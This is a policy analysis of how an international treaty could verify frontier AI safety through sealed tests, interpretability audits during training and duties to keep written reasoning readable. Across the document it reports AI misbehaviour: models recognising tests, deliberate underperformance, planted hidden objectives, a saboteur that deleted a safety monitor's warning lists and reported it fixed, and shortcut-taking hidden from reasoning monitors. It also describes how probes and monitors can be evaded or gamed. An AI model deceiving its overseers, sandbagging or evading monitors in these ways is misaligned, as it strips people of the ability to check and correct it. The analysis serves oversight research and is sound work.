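The 3/n bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption, and developers' own safety reports, called system cards, have described it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Nexairi's summary of a UK AISI paper reports that two Claude models could tell tests from real use when asked directly, although one raised the subject less often unprompted.

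A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and that it fails to recognise a share u of the tests. Only u × n trials then provide any evidence, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(u × n)

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence about real use as 300 trials it does not recognise. The failure rate could then be as high as 10,000 in a million uses, ten times the limit if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about real use, however many trials there are. Testers also do not know what share of tests the model recognises. They can count how often it mentions being tested, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning it.

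Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while calling the task a simulation that people should use responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the request was real. In the English tests, graders noticed at least two cases of this awareness in one model and five in the other, mostly prompted by simulated tools that looked artificial.

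More realistic tools would make tests harder for a model to recognise, as would mixing test questions with recorded requests from real users. In a treaty test, the developer might also signal to the model that it is being tested by adding an instruction that appears only during testing. Including the standing instructions in the hash would reveal the added instruction, but it would not reveal whether the model had learned to recognise the style of the questions.

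MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, expects minimal versions of sealed testing to be available soon, though perhaps not on chips that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It is much less confident in the tests themselves, because AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators can learn to measure them. Evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. Governments could therefore certify fairly soon that an agreed program ran on a particular model and produced a particular score, but that score would not yet be enough to certify that the model was safe.

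### What governments have tried

The main international effort is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the NAAIMES guidance. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

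The network has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first as a proof of concept in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

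In the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or website, and some were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. Human graders passed an average of 46% of one model's attempts and 23% of the other's. These low pass rates exaggerate the danger, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, and their main aim was to improve the tests. They had difficulty getting the same task to work in all nine languages, partly because translators sometimes changed a name in the instructions but not in the simulated tool.

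The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is a more lasting product. It covers only automated tests of ability, leaving out adversarial testing, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A treaty on dangerous models would rely heavily on the tests the guidance leaves out. The network plans to focus on agents next.

Testing models before release has depended on goodwill. UK AISI has tested leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers.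 The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If a close ally can lose access this easily, a rival would want the treaty to include a right to test and a deadline for providing the model.

The Kimi K3 tests are the clearest case of governments jointly testing a rival state's model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the testers did not need the kind of access that a treaty would have to guarantee for a secret model. CAISI had earlier evaluated other Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. Such testing is useful,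 but it does not involve China's participation. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects in the US-China dialogue could begin to involve China, and the published NAAIMES guidance would give the two sides something to discuss without revealing secrets.

Testing can also cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a British laboratory lost control of a Chinese model in this way, the two governments could dispute whether the tester or the developer was responsible. A treaty should settle that in advance and set minimum standards for containing the model.

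### Which tests states might share

Governments would probably be willing to share some tests more readily than others:

| Subject | Could share | Would probably refuse to share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Test methods, overall scores, harmless sample questions | Detailed questions and answers about making a weapon |
| Hacking | Results on simulated networks that both sides can inspect | Tests using unknown flaws in real software; scores of military models |
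| Loss of control | Test designs, simulated environments, many results | Private versions held back for later tests |

The two governments share an interest in keeping models from helping terrorists develop biological weapons. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates information into tiers for the public, for trusted recipients and for private disclosure. It places a model's specific weaknesses in the private tier. A treaty could adopt similar tiers and allow the most dangerous questions to be run in sealed environments. Each government might still suspect that the other's questions would reveal what its military laboratories know.

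Hacking ability would be harder to test. A high score would reveal a military advantage as well as a danger, so governments would hesitate to disclose it to a rival. Tests built around unknown software flaws are even more sensitive, because the flaws lose much of their value to an intelligence agency once somebody fixes them. States could agree on a simulated network with known flaws, but a model's performance there might not match its performance against real defences.

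Tests for loss of control contain fewer secrets. They might examine whether a model disables its monitoring, copies itself without permission or lies about what it has done. Governments have little to gain from a model that does these things, and Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, so this is probably the best subject for a first joint exercise with China. Evaluation awareness also does the most damage to these tests, because they are meant to show how a model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested. Sharing the tests widely would make them easier for later models to recognise. The two governments could instead share a design, then each build unpublished tests from it and replace them after every round.

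## Interpretability audits during training

A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Interpretability could help, because it lets auditors examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. An agreement could require developers to run such audits at set points in training, when they can still change the model or stop training it. None of the laws, bills, codes or treaty drafts described so far requires this, and researchers disagree about whether the methods are good enough to make compulsory.

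### Work, access and results

A treaty could impose three quite different duties:

- Work: the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and runs an agreed set of analyses on each one.
- Access: the developer lets outside auditors examine the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.
- Result: the developer shows that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues without revealing it.

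| Duty | Evidence of compliance | How a developer could cheat | What compliance proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Hashed checkpoints, and outputs that inspectors can reproduce | Choose uninformative prompts, or leave out a stage of training | The developer ran the analyses |
| Access | Auditors' own records and reports | Cause delays, or supply a different model | Outsiders had a chance to find problems |
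| Result | A test that reliably finds hidden objectives, which nobody has | Train the model to pass the test | The model has no hidden objective, if the test works |

The duty to run the analyses is the easiest to verify. An inspector could pick a checkpoint at random, repeat the analysis in a secure facility and compare the outputs. A missing checkpoint would be a clear breach, and the treaty could require the developer to suspend training until it had explained the gap. But compliance with this duty also proves the least about whether the model is safe, because a developer could run every analysis, misread a worrying sign and still comply fully.

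If the treaty required a checkpoint for every 10^25 FLOP of training, a site with ten thousand H100s would save one about every 29 days, but a developer could change the model's behaviour with far less training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in some models with only 6,000 sample conversations, half of which were ordinary chats. The treaty should therefore also require a checkpoint after each separate stage of training. Storage would be cheap, because a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model would fit on a few large hard drives.

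Auditors can also compare a series of checkpoints to see what has changed in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. However, the extra training was narrow and may have left clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually over a long training run.

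### Four ways to look inside a model

A language model converts each token into a long list of activations and transforms the list in dozens of successive layers. The simplest way to read such a list is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > c

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's multipliers and c is the cut-off. If the activations are 1.5, 0.4 and 2, and the multipliers are 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 3.6, so a probe with a cut-off of 3 would raise an alarm. Real probes use thousands of activations. To choose the multipliers, researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers they already know to be honest or deceptive, then find the multipliers that best separate the two groups. The probe may detect some other difference between the groups,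 such as an unusual style of writing.

Sparse autoencoders don't need examples of deception. A single activation rarely stands for one idea, because models store more concepts than they have activations and so mix them together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of separate patterns, called features:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is that feature's current strength. The method is called sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. People, or another AI model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those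 figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most, so an auditor who sees no feature for deception may have missed it.

Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to lead to the answer, Austin. By 2025 researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

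Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. Researchers add or subtract a pattern and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Auditors can use steering to check whether a feature is labelled correctly. If weakening a feature labelled "this is a test" makes no difference to the model's behaviour in tests, the label may be wrong.

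### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers:

- 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them;
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

The probe raises 10,094 alarms and is right in 95 cases, or about 1%. The general calculation is

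P(deceptive, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The result depends heavily on how common deception is. If 1 answer in 100 were deceptive, about 49% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. To match that rate when only 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe could flag at most about 1 in 10,100 honest answers.

Counting the alarms would not reveal the deceptive model either. A completely honest model would trigger about 10,000 alarms in a million answers, only 94 fewer than the deceptive one, and the count typically varies by about 100 by chance.

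A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the probe and its errors were independent, both checks would flag about 90 deceptive and 100 honest answers. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many errors, so the second check should use a different method, such as having a person read the flagged answers. Under a treaty, an alarm should therefore lead to closer examination and not directly to a penalty.

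### Searching for planted goals

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective by deliberately training one into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

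This is good evidence for requiring access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are too few to show how often such an audit would succeed.

AI agents can repeat the game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one attempt, interpretability led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test confirmed it. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were crucial to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

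Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked them to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

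After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperformers and wrongly classified all three honest models as underperforming. Linear probes correctly flagged one underperformer on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them. In a second round, the auditors could train the models further, and they classified two correctly. A single correct worked example restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better for restoring ability than for detecting underperformance.

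People had trained those underperforming models specifically to fool evaluators, so they resemble what a treaty inspector would face if a government wanted its model to look weak. A model that learned to underperform without such training might be easier to catch, for example if it wrote down its plan. Taylor and colleagues caution that such a model might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

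The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. It works without access to the model's internals but requires more control over the input than a public chatbot normally allows.

The interpretability tools were less useful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse, because it followed false leads. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models admitted to faults they did not have.

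With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. But two tools that did not examine the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the autoencoder identified features about programming problems that pointed to the hidden behaviour, cheating on coding tests, but the investigator did not follow them up.

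These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was a key to winning the earlier game. The training method may explain some of the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and Marks's team used such documents. The investigator in *AuditBench* was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles a goal a frontier model might acquire by accident.

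### What companies do before release

Anthropic has used some of these methods on real models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran an "alignment audit", a search for traits such as flattery and hidden goals. It also used its investigator agent, which has interpretability tools, to examine models outside the games.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes a more direct use of steering. When researchers weakened internal patterns connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests, which ordinary questioning could not easily have shown. The researchers also compared the model's features early and late in the training that followed its initial training on text. This comparison is close to what a treaty might require, but Anthropic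 chose the method and checkpoints itself.

A later check of Anthropic's release process relied on behaviour alone. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman had two hours to review them without knowing which versions were which. He classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

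The automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of results. This supports keeping people involved in an audit. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the experiment does not show whether the process would catch a model that conceals its aims.

### What the rules say now

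The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to regulating this work. It treats a lack of "explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. Its examples of evaluation methods include adversarial testing and experiments on models with planted faults, but not interpretability. Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate access" to a model, including activations "as appropriate".

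This access rule does not cover most checks made during training. The Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute, but it exempts these evaluations from the appendix that contains the rule on activations. The full rules apply at least once, before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore comply without anyone examining the model's internals during training.

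Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice. They propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do | Corresponding standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Best practice |
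| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as selected activations | State of the art |
| White-box | See all activations and train the model further | More innovative methods |

On this reading, much of the work described above would need access that the Code classes as beyond the state of the art. Outside evaluators usually get black-box access and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

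American law leaves the choice of methods largely to companies. The annual audits in the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law could check whether a company had done interpretability work only if its safety framework promised that work. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a right to request copies of a model during training. This would give inspectors the checkpoints they need, but the draft does not tell them to look for hidden objectives.

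Access creates a security problem, which Charnock and colleagues would address by giving evaluators a controlled interface to the model. This may not be enough between rival states. In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, each layer produces 8,192 activations per token, which take up about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That is more than 40 times the output of the 3,000-question pass-or-fail test described earlier. Auditors would probably have to examine the activations in a sealed environment or a jointly guarded data centre and take out only their conclusions.

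### Whether to require an immature science

Amodei argued in his essay that the work is urgent. He compared the goal to a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and was willing to bet that interpretability would reach it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work.

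Even so, he opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He also wanted export controls to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and they could spend some of that time on interpretability. A treaty that slowed both the United States and China could provide the same time without requiring a lead. In 2025 Amodei thought competition would make any slowdown impossible if the two countries were level, but in July 2026 he signed the statement calling for tools to pace AI development.

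Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the scan will ever be reliable enough. He argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that auditors can find evidence of deception but will struggle to prove that there is none. Even if they understood 99.9% of a model, the deception could be in the rest. He accepts that behavioural tests have equally serious flaws and recommends using both, since they may fail in different ways. In an interview with Wiblin, he called the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead". If Nanda is right, no one could honestly meet a requirement to show that a model has no hidden objective.

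One reader of Nanda's essay argued that companies polish a chatbot's answers much more thoroughly than researchers polish a test model's, so internal evidence could be more valuable in real models than experiments suggest. Another doubted that internal evidence would persuade anyone else that a model was deceptive. A government accusing a rival would face the same difficulty. Beijing could dismiss an American auditor's label for a feature much more easily than a recording of the model disabling a safety monitor. Auditors could therefore use internal signs to decide where to look and then try to reproduce the suspected behaviour.

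A mandate could also lock in methods that researchers would otherwise abandon. Sparse autoencoders were a leading method that quickly lost favour. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and the team made basic research on them a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent improvement from combining them with simpler methods. Neither result rules out other uses. But if a treaty had required sparse autoencoders a year or two earlier, companies' researchers might have kept working on them while better methods went unused. Amending the treaty could have required every party's consent.

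This is a good reason to keep particular methods out of a treaty, but only a weak objection to requiring checkpoints, because saved weights remain useful whichever method succeeds. If a problem appeared later, auditors could examine an old checkpoint with a new tool. Negotiators could write the duties to save checkpoints and admit auditors into the treaty, and let a technical body revise the list of analyses every six months. That body could drop any method that performed badly in new audit games, in which auditors examine fresh models without knowing what behaviours were planted in them.

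Developers could train models against any published list of probes. If a developer rewarded a model for not triggering a probe, the model might learn to evade the probe without becoming more honest. Auditors should therefore keep some probes secret, and inspectors who re-run parts of the training should check whether the code uses the published probes as a reward.

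## A duty to keep a model's written reasoning readable

Most interpretability methods need access to a model's internals, but anyone who has a model's written reasoning can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Their joint position paper, with authors from several rival companies, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect what an overseer can learn from the text. It did not propose a treaty, but governments could turn its request into a fairly cheap duty on developers of frontier models:

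- Training: do not reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning.
- Design: do not build models that can reason at length without text.
- Reporting: test how much the reasoning reveals and disclose the results for each major model.

Only the reporting part of this duty has some legal basis. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) writes that the EU's Code of Practice turns the position paper's request into a filing to the AI Office. On training, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", but a company could ignore that advice without breaking any promise.

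### Why the text is useful evidence

A language model calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take before writing something down. Roughly speaking, a model with 100 layers must write ten tokens and read them back to solve a problem that needs 1,000 steps in sequence. On hard problems the text therefore works as the model's memory, and an overseer may find a plan there before the model acts on it.

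Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI tested this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) by looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. An older, weaker model could effectively catch o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and this could work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman (2026) report a more serious example in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that breached Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

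A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it computes. A model can settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, or hide information in its choice of words. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, though a written plan to cheat is much stronger evidence of bad behaviour.

### How a penalty changes the text

Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and writes in its reasoning that it will make the test pass without fixing the bug. If the scoring program penalises that sentence, the model can improve its score by fixing the bug or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out is often easier, and the model still gets the reward for a passing test.

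Google described a real case in October 2026. As Dragan and Popa explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
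| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the answers associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the associated features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone counting the terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

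This was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run where scoring excluded the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause of the difference.

The damage probably depends on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of readability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

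Some pressure can even help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own answers. They based the reward on mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. If an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the reasoning settles which, the reasoning supplies one bit of information. The researchers deliberately degraded the reasoning of three kinds of model, and the method made it more useful to monitors in all three. A treaty that banned every reward based on reasoning would also ban this method. A ban with exceptions for approved methods would be safer than a general permission to "improve" reasoning, which could allow developers to train models to write reasoning that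 only looks good.

### Why readability is declining anyway

Developers can avoid every such penalty and still end up with models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control what its reasoning reveals. Better initial training and some design changes improved reasoning without text. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models could increase that control. Both signs are imperfect, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

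The finding about initial training is the most awkward for a treaty. Researchers measure progress in initial training by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably lets models do more work without written reasoning. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, because doing so makes models better at almost everything. A duty to prevent any decline in readability would therefore come close to banning better models, so drafters would have to limit it to particular training methods and designs.

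A model's design also affects how readable its reasoning is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor its reasoning. Press reports attribute some of this to a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed that. The decline varies between models. According to Davies and Bearman, Google found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still judged its reasoning legible and informative. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could weaken oversight more broadly, including audits before release and investigations after incidents.

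### What an inspector would need to see

Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether an outsider could verify them. Training pressure on reasoning is the best-documented cause of concealment, but it scored only 1 for verifiability. Access to the raw reasoning scored 5. These scores assume an outsider who depends on what the company chooses to disclose. A treaty inspector could demand more:

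- the program that calculates rewards, with the instructions for any model that acts as a judge;
- a sample of what each judge received;
- the rules for choosing training examples, including examples written by other models;
- the model's design;
- checkpoints from before and after each stage of training.

With these records, an inspector could test the rule on rewards directly. The inspector would take a recorded task x, reasoning c and answer y, swap in unrelated reasoning c′, and calculate the reward R again. If the content of the reasoning has no influence, then

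R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

The replacement reasoning should be the same length as the original, because many developers reward shorter reasoning to save money, so a difference in length could change the reward. Random samples would expose a judge that routinely reads the reasoning, but could miss a penalty applied to only a few tasks. Re-running samples of the training would help show that the developer had supplied the real reward program.

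This test would miss some pressure on the reasoning. A developer could select thousands of examples with harmless-looking reasoning and train the model to imitate them without calculating any reward, so the inspector needs the selection rules. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding attractive answers may change the reasoning, since many of the same weights produce both. No treaty could forbid rewarding good answers, so inspectors would have to compare checkpoints to see how much the reasoning had changed.

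The rule on design needs a number that both sides can calculate. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends reporting opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. As a rough illustration, a model that runs through 100 layers once has a depth of 100, and one that loops through them four times has a depth of 400. Inspectors could calculate this from the design without running the model, and a treaty could cap it much as other proposals cap compute. A cap would block long chains of hidden steps, but better initial training would still let models do more within the permitted depth.

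All this access would expose commercial secrets. Competitors can train their own models on raw reasoning, and Anthropic has warned of a high risk of leaks if it shares details of its designs. Some companies have still given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. Models with published weights would be partly easier to check, because anyone can run them, read their reasoning and examine their design, but the weights do not reveal how the developer scored the models in training.

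### How a developer could improve its score

A treaty would also need a standard measure of how much the reasoning reveals. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for a metric called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores about 0.86. Flagging everything scores zero, because it clears no good cases. But a published test is one that developers can train on, and other measures have weaknesses of their own:

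| Test | What it measures | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Whether a person can follow the reasoning | Train the model to write fluent text that leaves out what matters |
| Hints | Whether the reasoning admits that a planted hint changed the answer | Train the model to mention hints in the usual test format |
| Paraphrase | Whether rewording the reasoning hurts performance, a sign of hidden codes | Choose tasks the model can do without its reasoning |
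| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Compare it with a poor monitor of actions |

The uplift score is especially easy to inflate. If a monitor catches 85% of bad behaviour when it sees the reasoning and 60% when it sees only the actions, the uplift is 25 points. Using a weaker actions-only monitor that catches 30% raises the uplift to 55 points, although the reasoning is no more informative.

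OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a developer could also make a model look easier to monitor by testing it at its longest reasoning setting and selling it mostly at a shorter one. Measuring the length of the reasoning is a poor substitute for testing how well it can be monitored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that extra loops left the amount of text about the same on most tasks, and that changes in length did not track changes in how useful the text was to a monitor.

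*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for legibility and for whether the text contains all the reasoning needed. It acknowledges that the scores don't check whether a model has added text to manipulate them. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly to make gaming harder, but this makes companies hard to compare. Their audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed part of what they recommend and often measured it differently. For a treaty, some shared tests would be worth the risk of gaming, as long as inspectors also had unpublished ones and chose the settings themselves.

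Inspectors should retest older models whenever a better test appears. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

### What one side gains by abandoning text

Written reasoning can hold far less information than a model's internal activations. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, while one layer's activations in a model such as Llama 3.3 70B take up about 131,000 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but a model that passed activations directly to its next step, instead of writing text, could keep information that text loses. It might also need to produce fewer tokens, which would make it cheaper to run.

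Nobody has published a reliable figure for this advantage in frontier models. If readable reasoning required 10% more compute for the same performance, a developer would make up the difference in about a month at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed for the draft treaty (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.087 years). If it required twice the compute, this would take about seven and a half months. Governments might accept a month's delay for better oversight, but a delay of more than seven months would tempt either side to cheat and make each worry that the other had already started.

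Developers can somewhat reduce the computation a model uses for reasoning while keeping that reasoning in text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained three small models to write less and found that monitors could still use most of the remaining text. But the reasoning usually became a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and heavier compression did more harm.

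Public criticism has not been enough to stop companies from releasing less readable models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper and has warned against a race into unmonitorability, as Constantin reports. OpenAI still released Astra, after disclosing the decline. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Companies could reply that a less readable model is acceptable if it behaves better, and Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. But without readable reasoning, overseers lose one of their best ways of checking whether a model does behave better.

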